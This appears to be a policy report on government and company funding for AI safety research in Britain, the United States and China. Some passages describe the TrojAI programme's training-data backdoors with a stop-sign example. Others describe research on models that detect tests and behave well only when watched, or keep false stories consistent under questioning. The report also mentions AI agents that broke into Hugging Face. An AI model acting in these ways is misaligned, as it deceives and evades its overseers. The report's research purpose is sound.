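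This has some merit. A developer that feared a ban would have good reason to share its models late and disclose as little as possible. A regulator would also need a defensible standard for when a model is too dangerous to release, and testing cannot yet provide one for many risks. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, had asked for more money for AISI in its Budget submission, and its *Budget Bytes* shows that industry is comfortable with the present arrangement.

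That support is also a reason for some suspicion. A company gets expert testing from the institute but can decline it, so the results come only from models that developers chose to share, which may be the ones they were least worried about.

Parliament could make testing compulsory while leaving the decision on release to the company. AISI would then no longer depend on companies' goodwill, and nobody would have to decide in advance what counts as too dangerous. Such a law could cover any company that sells its models in Britain, but it would work less well in a dispute like September's, when an American developer would have faced a British legal duty and a contrary request from its own government.

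### Small grants to outside researchers

AISI also funds researchers outside the institute. Its Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and non-profit organisations in any country, according to the institute's *Grants* page. The fund covers four areas of AI security, and applicants may also propose other topics. AISI's larger grant programme, the Alignment Project, combines public money with contributions from companies.

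The fund moves quickly by academic standards. Applicants first send a short expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants spend about two weeks developing a full proposal with an AISI researcher, then receive a decision within four weeks. This collaboration gives AISI more influence over the research than an ordinary open grant would, and may lead researchers towards questions AISI already has in mind.

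AISI asks for projects that would not happen without its money. This test of additionality, the part of a result that the funding causes, is difficult to apply because every applicant has a reason to say their project qualifies. AISI also normally pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on agreed milestones. A large university can cover salaries in the meantime, but a small non-profit may struggle, even though it is more likely to need the grant.

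The Systemic Safety Grants, announced at an international AI summit in Seoul, were AISI's first grant scheme. They support research on what could go wrong when hospitals, banks and power grids all rely on AI, including failures that spread from one system to another. AISI chose 20 projects, which were still under way when it last updated its page on the scheme. The page lists no results.

### ARIA looks for mathematical guarantees

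ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme addresses the main weakness of AISI's method, which is that testing cannot rule out failures that nobody thought to look for. ARIA has committed £59 million to the programme, about one year of AISI's planned budget. DSIT plans to raise ARIA's total budget from £220 million in 2026/27 to £400 million in 2029/30, so the agency can afford to fund research that may fail.

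In this method, researchers write a mathematical description, called a world model, of the surroundings in which a system will operate. They also write a specification, which states exactly what must never happen. A person or an AI then proves that the system will meet the specification in every situation the world model allows. Finding the proof may be very hard, but a simple program can check it, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. People could therefore use a proof even if they do not trust the AI that produced it.

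For example, a water tank holds 1,000 litres and fills at no more than 10 litres a minute. A controller checks the level once a minute and shuts the inlet if the tank contains 980 litres or more. The level can rise by at most 10 litres between checks, so it never passes 990 litres. This reasoning establishes that the tank cannot overflow, with more certainty than any number of test runs could provide.

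The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If a burst pipe lets in 30 litres a minute, the tank can overflow even if the proof is correct. ARIA's researchers therefore want cautious models that include everything that could happen, along with some things that could not. This is manageable for a tank but much harder for a chatbot that talks to millions of people, because nobody can write down everything they might do with its answers.

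ARIA divides the programme into tools and applications. *Funded projects* describes theory teams, mostly at universities, that are designing languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs. They are meant to produce a single dissertation-length definition of these languages. Other groups are building the software platform and studying how people and institutions would use it.

The programme's emphasis appears to have shifted towards computer security. ARIA's brief for the theory teams describes future "Safeguarded AI systems" whose own behaviour people would verify. The programme now aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical computer systems and the machines they control, and its open funding call is for cybersecurity. ARIA lists several of the theory projects as closed, including one at Edinburgh on the programme's core mathematics, although they may have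 finished their work.

Such a shift makes sense because software is one of the easiest things to prove claims about. A program's code specifies its behavior far more completely than any description could specify that of a hospital or a city. Verified software is also urgently needed now that AI models can find flaws in code faster than people can repair them. But it would protect its users against a dangerous model without making the model itself safer.

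## The Alignment Project and the AI Biosecurity Lab: public money joined with company money

The Alignment Project, AISI's largest grant programme, is a pooled fund paid for by several governments, companies and donors. It supports research on alignment, and on how to stop an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to. Two of the contributors, OpenAI and Anthropic, build the kind of systems the researchers study. In October 2026 the British government announced a second and larger partnership with the same two companies, the AI Biosecurity Lab. The companies are contributing mainly model credits to the lab, which makes its headline figure much harder to interpret.

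### Who pays into the Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with a little over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This was a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put it at about $20 million and estimated that Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest donor, had given about $12 million to technical alignment projects in the previous year.

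New partners added £12 million in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI's grant of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) was nearly half of the increase and about a fifth of the new total.

| Partner | Joined | Announced contribution |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2025 | Runs the programme; gives grants and advice from its researchers |
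| UK Research and Innovation; ARIA | July 2025 | Support, with no separate amount |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute; CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation | July 2025 | $1 million for four Canadian projects |
| Amazon Web Services | July 2025 | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Computing, with no separate amount |
| Schmidt Sciences; Halcyon Futures; Safe AI Fund | July 2025 | Support, with no separate amounts |
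| OpenAI | February 2026 | About £5.6 million as a grant |
| Microsoft; Australia's AI Safety Institute | February 2026 | Support, with no separate amounts |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Sympatico Ventures | February 2026 | Support, with no separate amounts |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | February 2026 | Help with administering OpenAI's grant |

The amounts in the table add up to about £11 million. The British announcements do not break down the other £16 million, so it is unclear how much of it comes from British taxpayers. It is also unclear whether the totals include Amazon's credits. If they do, up to a third of the funding at launch was computing time.

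Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, questioned whether safety spending could keep pace with the industry's growth. The fund's £27 million would have covered about 18 hours of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses in the first half of 2026. But the fund mostly pays for university research, where a few hundred thousand pounds can support a small team for a year or two.

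### How AISI chose the projects

Researchers at universities, non-profits and companies in any country could apply for between £50,000 and £1 million. They first submitted up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would produce and 200 on the budget. AISI's researchers then judged each proposal on five criteria, all of which it had to meet: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver it.

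AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applications. The winning projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI later put the total at over £27 million for over 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each.

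Each shortlisted applicant had three or four weeks to improve the proposal with help from an AISI researcher. A separate panel then assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions. The separate panel matters because a researcher who has spent weeks improving a proposal is likely to favour it.

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set a first-stage deadline of 10 September 2025 and scheduled the shortlist for a week later. Reviewers with only a week may reject an unusual idea that takes longer to understand. Applicants rejected at this stage received no individual feedback.

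Universities and non-profits normally received grants, usually paid monthly after they had done the work, as in AISI's smaller Challenge Fund. Companies could receive venture capital, which is money from a private investor in return for part-ownership.

### What the researchers are studying

The projects draw on fields as different as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Four of them give an idea of the range.

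LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes explanations and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. This helps only if their messages reflect what the components actually compute, which is hard to confirm. LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own goals, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone. The project also tracks where training data came from and how trustworthy it is.

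Researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, are studying whether models can detect that they are being tested. The two-year British grant pays for five people to work on this full time, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026). The question bears directly on AISI's own evaluations, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would look safer than it is.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules, such as those of an auction, so that people pursuing their own interests still produce a good result. One of their topics is memory, which developers can erase in an AI system but an employer cannot erase in an employee. An inspector might, for example, question a system about the same event twice and erase its memory in between, so that it could not use its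 first answer to keep a false story consistent.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make training more predictable. An optimiser is the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Many settings of those numbers can work equally well on the training examples but make the model behave differently later, and developers cannot easily predict which one the optimiser will reach. The Stanford team is testing an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, researchers might be able to calculate how likely training is to produce undesirable settings, and then change that probability.

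AISI's descriptions of these projects include their aims but no findings. This is normal, because AISI announced the awards only in February 2026 and recommended that projects last up to two years.

### The second round

In February the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the government both promised a second round for summer 2026. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely and gave no reason for the change, though AISI still expected to offer other academic grants.

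A lack of money may have been part of the problem. The first round awarded the whole £27 million, so a second would have needed new contributions, and AISI's own planned budget had just fallen. This is a general weakness of pooled funds, whose organisers may have to persuade each partner again before every round, while a government department can set a grant budget for several years.

The delay also wasted some work. AISI's researchers had spent weeks helping to improve 41 shortlisted proposals that AISI did not fund. It had told unsuccessful applicants they could revise their proposals and reapply. The 41 proposals could at least serve as a comparison group for measuring what the grants achieved.

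### How Canada takes part

Canada joined the fund without setting up a new international programme of its own. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four projects at Canadian universities. Each receives $165,000 for one year, with the possibility of a second year, as well as computing time and expert support. The grants are towards the bottom of the Alignment Project's range.

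The first year of all four projects costs $660,000. Extending every project for a second year on the same terms would bring the total to $1.32 million, so CIFAR would need more than its $1 million.

CIFAR runs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the Canadian government set up in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The four grants brought that programme to sixteen projects, so they are a small part of Canada's effort. All the money went to researchers in Canada, while some of the British money went abroad, for example to Tübingen.

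This arrangement suits a smaller country because its researchers get access to AISI's specialists and its government keeps control over where its own money goes. The money is "pooled" only in a loose sense, since at least some partners fund particular projects instead of paying into a common account.

In one of the Canadian projects, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta wants to estimate the probability of failures so rare that ordinary tests would miss them. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations. A tester who tries 10,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of seeing it. If no failures appear, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the true rate. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million conversations without a failure. Statisticians in other fields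 have methods for estimating the probability of rare events with far fewer trials, and Jiang plans to adapt them to language models.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

Unlike AISI, the AI Biosecurity Lab is to be an independent non-profit organisation. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will begin by using AI to detect new biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

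The government will contribute £100 million. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind plans to collaborate on research, and Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology, will share its models and expertise. The Cabinet Office put no value on these last two contributions.

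Unlike the Alignment Project, the lab is meant to make society better prepared for an outbreak, whether or not AI helped to cause it. A better vaccine would reduce the damage from a virus that a model helped someone make, but it would not make the model less likely to help. Most of the lab's initial work is therefore research on AI risk only in a broad sense.

Stan (2026) noted in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the government had not named a director, site or start date for the lab, or said how many years the £100 million would cover. If the money has to last ten years, the lab will have £10 million a year, about a sixth of AISI's planned budget for 2026/27.

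### What model credits are worth

The Cabinet Office described the lab as having up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. The total is misleading, because up to two thirds of it cannot pay for staff, buildings or equipment.

The list price of the credits, their cost to the companies and their value to the lab can differ widely. If the lab ran for five years with 100 employees, the companies' £200 million in credits would come to £400,000 of model use per employee each year.

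- **The list price** is £200 million.
- **The cost to the companies** might be £80 million, if each pound of sales costs them 40 pence in computing. It would be higher if their chips were fully occupied, because the companies would then have to turn away paying customers to serve the lab.
- **The saving to the lab** is £50 million in cash over the five years, if it would otherwise have spent £100,000 per employee each year on model use. It can still use the other £150 million of credits, but only for work that it would not have considered worth the price.

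On these assumptions, the contribution is worth between £50 million and £200 million to the lab. It could be worth less if staff leave credits unused, which may be likely at a new organisation that has to hire scientists before it can run many experiments. The companies could also give less than the headline amount, because it is stated as "up to".

Credits can be worth more than their price if they come with access that ordinary users cannot buy. For example, a developer may allow a trusted laboratory to make advanced biology requests that it blocks for other users, and for vaccine research that permission could matter more than the discount. The Cabinet Office included access and technical support in Anthropic's £100 million, but did not value them separately from the credits.

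A laboratory that builds its methods around a donated model also comes to depend on the donor. When the credits run out, it must pay the normal price or rebuild its tools on another model. The American government could interrupt the laboratory's access, as it did with AISI's early access in September 2026.

A clear announcement would list cash and computing credits separately, with the period they cover and the prices used to value the credits. This matters more as donations of computing grow. Earlier in October, the chip company Nvidia pledged $250 million of computing, and no cash, for AI safety research in Britain, according to Stan. If computing becomes plentiful, the main shortage will be money to pay people to use it.

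### Developers that fund research on their own products

Companies have a financial interest in what the Alignment Project finds. For example, a researcher might show that a widely used training method cannot produce a reliably safe model. That finding would be very useful to the public but expensive for a company that depends on the method. The company could protect itself by steering funding away from such research or delaying its publication.

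OpenAI denies any influence over the choice of projects. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it explained that its grant would pay for more of the proposals AISI had already vetted. At the average grant size, £5.6 million would cover about 12 projects. OpenAI also gave a good reason for funding outsiders: today's main alignment methods may fail on more advanced systems, and independent teams are more likely to be working on something different.

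The timing supports OpenAI's account, because OpenAI joined after AISI had closed the competition to new applications. But OpenAI's statement covers only its own money. AISI's guidance allowed each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria, and AISI warned applicants that other funders might set different grant terms. It made no exception for companies in either case. The published rules therefore did not prevent a company from rejecting a project it disliked, though they don't show that any company did so.

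The rules on publication are also weak. The AI Security Institute told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the project and its funding source. It advised them to check a funder's requirements before releasing results. Some control over dangerous findings is reasonable, but the same power could be used to delay a paper that was merely embarrassing.

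Researchers keep ownership of what they create, which gives them some protection, but the Alignment Project receives a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. A developer could therefore use a method that public money helped pay for. This is partly the purpose of the programme, because an alignment method does little good until developers adopt it. A company that contributes can also gain useful research as well as goodwill.

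AISI considers personal conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and the researcher who helps with an application does not judge it. AISI does not explain in the published answers what happens when it finds a conflict. This matters because several of the project's expert advisers have close ties to organisations with a stake in the project. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, Sydney Levine has a research post at Google DeepMind, and Bengio founded LawZero, which won a grant. AISI says the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, so they may have had no part in individual awards.

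People also move between the government and the companies. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded AISI, became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in expectation of the job. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, now leads Anthropic's international affairs and welcomed the new lab on the company's behalf, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026). Such moves are legal and common, but they make informal influence harder to rule out.

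AISI's own dependence on the companies may be the more serious problem. AISI relies on OpenAI and Anthropic for voluntary access to unreleased models, and now also for contributions to its grant programme. Its officials could become reluctant to fund a project that would anger either company, even if neither company asked them to refuse it.

AISI could reduce these risks and still accept company money. It could bar company funders from scoring applications, publish which partner paid for each project, and guarantee researchers the right to publish unless AISI itself judged the findings dangerous. A company that only wants to support independent research would lose nothing under these rules.

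The Biosecurity Lab needs similar protection for a different reason. It will work with Britain's medicines regulator and help inform the rules for AI-designed medicines, but it will also rely on companies that sell AI for scientific research. Its staff will also have a strong incentive to use the two donors' models, even when a rival's would be better. The Cabinet Office has promised a scientific advisory committee but has not yet said who will sit on it or what powers it will have.

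## The United States: research grants, a testing centre and voluntary agreements

Most frontier developers are American, but the federal government's testing centre has a much smaller budget than Britain's AISI. The government also funds risk research through university grants and through the research agencies of its military and intelligence services. It tries to influence companies' behaviour mostly through agreements they are free to leave.

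### University grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science, opened a programme on AI safety in February 2023. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), set aside $20 million, half for fiscal year 2023 and half for fiscal year 2024. A learning-enabled system is any system with a part that learns from data, so the programme covered self-driving cars and power grids as well as chatbots.

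Applicants could ask for up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four years if they also ran experiments on a real system. NSF expected to make at most five of the smaller awards and four of the larger ones at each deadline. If every project received the maximum, these awards would total $10 million, the full amount available for the year.

NSF was strict about what counted as safety. A team working on a delivery drone, for example, would have had to state in plain English what "safe" meant, such as never flying within two metres of a person. It would also have had to list the conditions under which this held and provide a way to check it. NSF refused projects that made a system safer only by making it better at its ordinary task. A fixed spending share would need the same rule, but the rule is easier to apply when reviewers judge each project before funding it. NSF also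 excluded research on defending systems against attackers, which ruled out much of the work on misuse.

NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, an average of about $1 million each. Judging by NSF's summaries, only two dealt mainly with AI that generates text or other content. In one, a Harvard team sought mathematical assurances that systems such as ChatGPT will behave as intended. In the other, researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois planned to develop algorithms that check the output of such systems and keep it within safety limits.

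Most of the other projects concerned robots, vehicles or control systems. Researchers at the University of Virginia, for example, planned to look for rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails, and then improve the software to prevent a repeat. These projects are useful safety work, but little of it is about large models. If the projects were of similar size, counting the whole $10.9 million as research on large models would overstate the amount more than fivefold.

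Open Philanthropy, the donor now called Coefficient Giving, was a partner in the programme and recommended a grant of $5 million to NSF, which was to pass the money on to researchers. If the programme's $20 million includes this grant, a quarter of the money was private. NSF barred the donor's employees from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

The programme has not continued. Its call for proposals had only two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, and NSF now lists it as archived. Some of the research is still under way. GrantEngine, a website that lists research funding, gives a date of 31 July 2027, probably the end date, for a project that uses small self-driving racing cars for testing.

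NSF may find it hard to pay for a successor. In May 2026 the House of Representatives' spending committee considered a budget of $7 billion for the agency in fiscal 2027, a cut of 20%, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). A new safety programme would have to compete with existing ones for less money. Congress provided $30 million in fiscal 2026 for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students computing power and data, but that money supports AI research in general, so probably only a small part will go to safety.

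### Intelligence research on hidden backdoors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, began a programme called TrojAI in 2019. It aimed to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. In a standard example, the attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker on them and labels them as speed-limit signs. The trained model then misreads any stop sign with such a sticker, so anyone can make a car drive past a stop sign by putting a sticker on it. Normal tests don't detect the backdoor because the model reads ordinary stop signs correctly.

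The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, trained large collections of models for the programme, some with backdoors and some without. Research teams then competed to tell them apart. Some teams searched for a small change to the input that reliably produced the same wrong answer, while others looked for traces of tampering in the numbers that make up the model. The competition began with models that classify images and later included language models.

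Research on detecting backdoors is relevant to alignment because a model could also learn by accident to behave well in most situations and badly in a few. TrojAI's organisers could measure how often each detector was right because they knew which models had backdoors, but nobody has that information about commercial models. Intelligence agencies also choose problems that matter to their own work, such as sabotage by a foreign power, and have less reason to pay for research on other kinds of harm.

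### The testing centre and its budget

NIST also houses the government's main centre for testing AI models. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI).

Its priorities also changed. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre. Two are about security: helping Americans use AI securely and protecting American AI from adversaries. The other three are spreading the use of AI through the economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking competition with China. The list does not include alignment or loss of human control, although tests of whether a system is secure enough to use could cover both.

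Sources give several figures for the centre's budget. The most common, $10 million for fiscal 2026, comes from the joint explanatory statement, in which negotiators from both chambers of Congress tell agencies how to use the money in a spending act. According to the passage quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million was for expanding this work through US CAISI, so the centre's figure is a maximum.

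In June 2026 NIST (2026) gave a slightly higher figure of $11.0 million, which the administration wanted to raise to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million. The centre may be able to draw on other NIST money, which would explain why some figures are higher than Congress's maximum.

For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended up to $15 million. Part of this would pay for grants on the security of AI chips and on ways to verify the chips' location, which could help reveal smuggling. The amount available for testing models would therefore rise by less than $5 million.

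| Fiscal year | Amount for US CAISI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Maximum in the statement accompanying the spending act |
| 2026 | $11.0 million | NIST's starting figure for its 2027 plans |
| 2027 | $28.0 million | The administration's request |
| 2027 | Up to $15 million, including grants on chip security | House committee's recommendation, May 2026 |

AISI's planned budget for 2026/27 is about $80 million. That is eight times the $10 million that Congress allowed US CAISI for fiscal 2026 and almost three times what the administration requested for 2027.

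The administration's request would more than double US CAISI's budget but cut the total for NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The House committee's figure for the laboratories is almost the same. The centre could then hire more AI specialists but might get less help from the rest of NIST.

NIST's overall budget is a poor guide to how much research it can do. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the agency's total rose by $690 million, to $1.85 billion, in the fiscal 2026 act. But $663 million of the increase was for outside projects chosen by members of Congress, and NIST's own research budget fell by $13 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, welcomed the act's "major increase" for NIST.

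The money also arrived late. Fiscal 2026 began in October 2025, but the spending act became law only on 23 January 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB6938* (2026). Gates and Szakal reported in late March, almost halfway through the fiscal year, that the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's plan for spending it. Such delays make it hard for a centre that competes with AI companies for staff to make job offers.

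The House committee's recommendation does not set a staff number for US CAISI. If each employee cost $300,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 33 people and leave nothing for computing. At the $600,000 assumed earlier for safety staff in companies, it would pay for about 17. In March 2026 the centre invited AI experts to express interest in working there, according to the trade publication Executive Gov (Smith, 2026).

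The committee would also require NIST to publish, within 180 days of the bill becoming law, a voluntary framework for checking and monitoring AI systems and guidance on the security risks of open-source models. A separate sum of up to $6 million would pay for standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Such screening could stop someone who had used a model to plan a biological attack from buying the materials.

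### What companies have agreed to

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the centre access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements are voluntary, and US CAISI, like AISI, cannot stop a release. It can test some models without the developer's help. In 2025 it evaluated publicly downloadable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that attackers could hijack them more easily than the American models it compared them with.

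The American government can still pressure companies without a law, as it did when it asked them to delay AISI's access to new models. Companies have good reason to listen, because the government buys their products, controls exports of the chips they use and can investigate them. But this pressure depends on what the White House wants at the time.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). It has no legal force. Trump described it as "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *‘Robust Internal Control’*, 2026).

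The outside auditors will need rules for deciding whether a model's safeguards are adequate, and no such rules are as settled as the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors use, which took decades to develop. NIST is an obvious body to write them, so the accord makes the small budget of US CAISI more important. If the companies choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

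A company that broke the accord might still face some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive consumers, and a false public claim about safety audits might count as deception. But the commission would have to prove it, and a company could avoid this risk by openly withdrawing from the accord.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Clayton's office oversees IARPA. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

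The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the federal government should play. The report is due at the beginning of February 2027, counting from Trump's announcement on 4 October. The force is also reviewing how companies report hacks, breaches and other failures to the government. In mid-October it told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

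The task force's recommendations are unlikely to include strict new rules. Its charter asks for ways to strengthen the federal response under powers the government already has. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that officials told the Wall Street Journal the government would still rely mainly on industry to manage risks. The White House could extend the task force's work beyond 120 days or hand its functions to a government agency.

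Giving this work to a permanent agency would help, because a temporary group of senior officials cannot run tests itself. US CAISI would be a natural choice if the government wanted technical staff to study the incidents that companies report. An intelligence agency could handle secret information more easily, but it would probably publish less, so outside researchers would learn little from the incidents.

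### Bills in Congress

Members of both parties have proposed giving the centre a firmer legal basis. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan wrote a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, dated 2 June. Its part on governing frontier AI includes a section on US CAISI. Another House bill, which the Democrat Ted Lieu published on his website, also has a section on the centre.

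In February two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a bill to establish standards, measurements and evaluation tools for AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). In June the House Science Committee voted 35 to 0 for a narrower bill, which would have NIST develop voluntary templates for documenting AI models.

US CAISI has already changed its name and priorities with a change of president. If Congress defined the centre's duties in law, a later administration could not abolish them on its own. But Congress usually sets an agency's duties in one act and its funding in another, so it could write US CAISI into law and still leave it with $10 million a year.

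The centre's 2027 budget was also still undecided after its first vote. The House Appropriations Committee approved the whole spending bill by only 32 to 28, according to *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026), and the House and the Senate still had to agree on a final version. When Congress misses the start of a fiscal year, it usually lets agencies continue at roughly the previous year's level, which would postpone any increase for US CAISI.

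All of these bills will lapse if they have not passed by 3 January 2027, when the Congress elected in November 2026 takes over. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, which begins about a month before the Super Intelligence Force is due to report.

### Should the federal government do more?

IFP argues that US CAISI cannot do its job on its present budget. The administration's own AI Action Plan relies on the centre to bring frontier expertise into government, develop evaluations and track new advances. IFP does not want a model's dangerous new ability to take the government by surprise.

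In April 2026, 26 companies, universities and other organisations asked for more money for NIST in a letter to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). The signatories included IFP, the software company Workday and a software trade association. They argued that NIST's work on measuring the risks of AI would build public trust and help the United States stay ahead. Some signatories do AI research and might benefit from a larger NIST budget, but the list shows that parts of the industry also want the government to have more expertise.

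Some of the pressure comes from people who build the models. In July 2026 employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Researchers' warnings about AI have also alarmed several Republican and Democratic lawmakers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

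The administration's main objection is that strict oversight would help China. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", because the leading country can deal better with threats from its adversaries. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called some AI leaders' warnings alarmist and said that the laboratories had to take responsibility themselves, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. Townhall, a conservative outlet, compared many claims about imminent attacks by rogue AI to science fiction, which is hard to maintain after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

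Public testing could also duplicate the work of companies, which know their own models best and have far more to spend. This is a good reason not to spend federal money repeating routine product tests. It is a weaker reason not to fund tests that require classified knowledge, or comparisons between rival companies' models, which no single developer can make with much credibility.

Fear of delay is an argument against compulsory testing, but hardly against a bigger budget for US CAISI, because a company can release a model without waiting for the results of a voluntary test. If Congress required a federal test before release, models would have to queue, and delays would be longer at a centre with a few dozen employees than at one with several hundred. Companies that expect such a law therefore have a reason to support a larger centre now.

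## China: safety research led by the state with little private money

In China, a company must file with a government regulator before it offers a chatbot to the public. The state can therefore keep a product off the market, which AISI and US CAISI cannot do. The state also employs or funds most of the people who study the risks of large models. Donors and independent organisations, which support much of this research in Britain and the United States, contribute little.

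### Development and security at the same time

China's official position is that it should develop AI and control its risks at the same time. In the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, regulators committed the state to "placing equal emphasis on development and security". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the principle covers both models that escape human control and models that produce content the Communist Party has banned.

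In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 top officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018, according to *AI Safety in China #20* by Concordia AI, a research organisation based in Beijing and Singapore. President Xi Jinping called for breakthroughs in basic research at the session. He also asked for systems to monitor risks, give early warning and respond to emergencies, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*.

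Chinese ministries have to both promote AI and write the rules for it. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents, as The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* explains. Universities, research institutes and companies that do sensitive AI research must also set up ethics committees, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

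Companies have the most specific duties. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, a company launching a public service that could influence opinion must first prepare a safety assessment of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms covering 31 categories of risk. It must also show that the model answers or refuses sensitive questions correctly, which can involve a bank of 20,000 to 70,000 questions. Regulators have accepted more than 6,000 filings, and a student start-up faces the same requirements as Alibaba. None of these duties sets a minimum level of spending on safety, such as the 10% that Zhang Yaqin proposed.

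### Who does the research and who pays for it

The largest institutions that work on AI safety in China all have other jobs as well.

| Institution | What it is | Safety work | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Runs a dedicated safety programme and tests models | Builds the InternLM family of models |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | State-backed research centre | Tests models | Trains its own models, such as Emu3.5 |
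| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under the industry ministry | Tests models and maintains a safety benchmark | Research and advice for the ministry |
| TC260 | National committee for cybersecurity standards | Writes safety frameworks and standards for AI | Standards for data and network security |
| Universities | Mostly public institutions | Publish much of the technical research | Teaching and general AI research |

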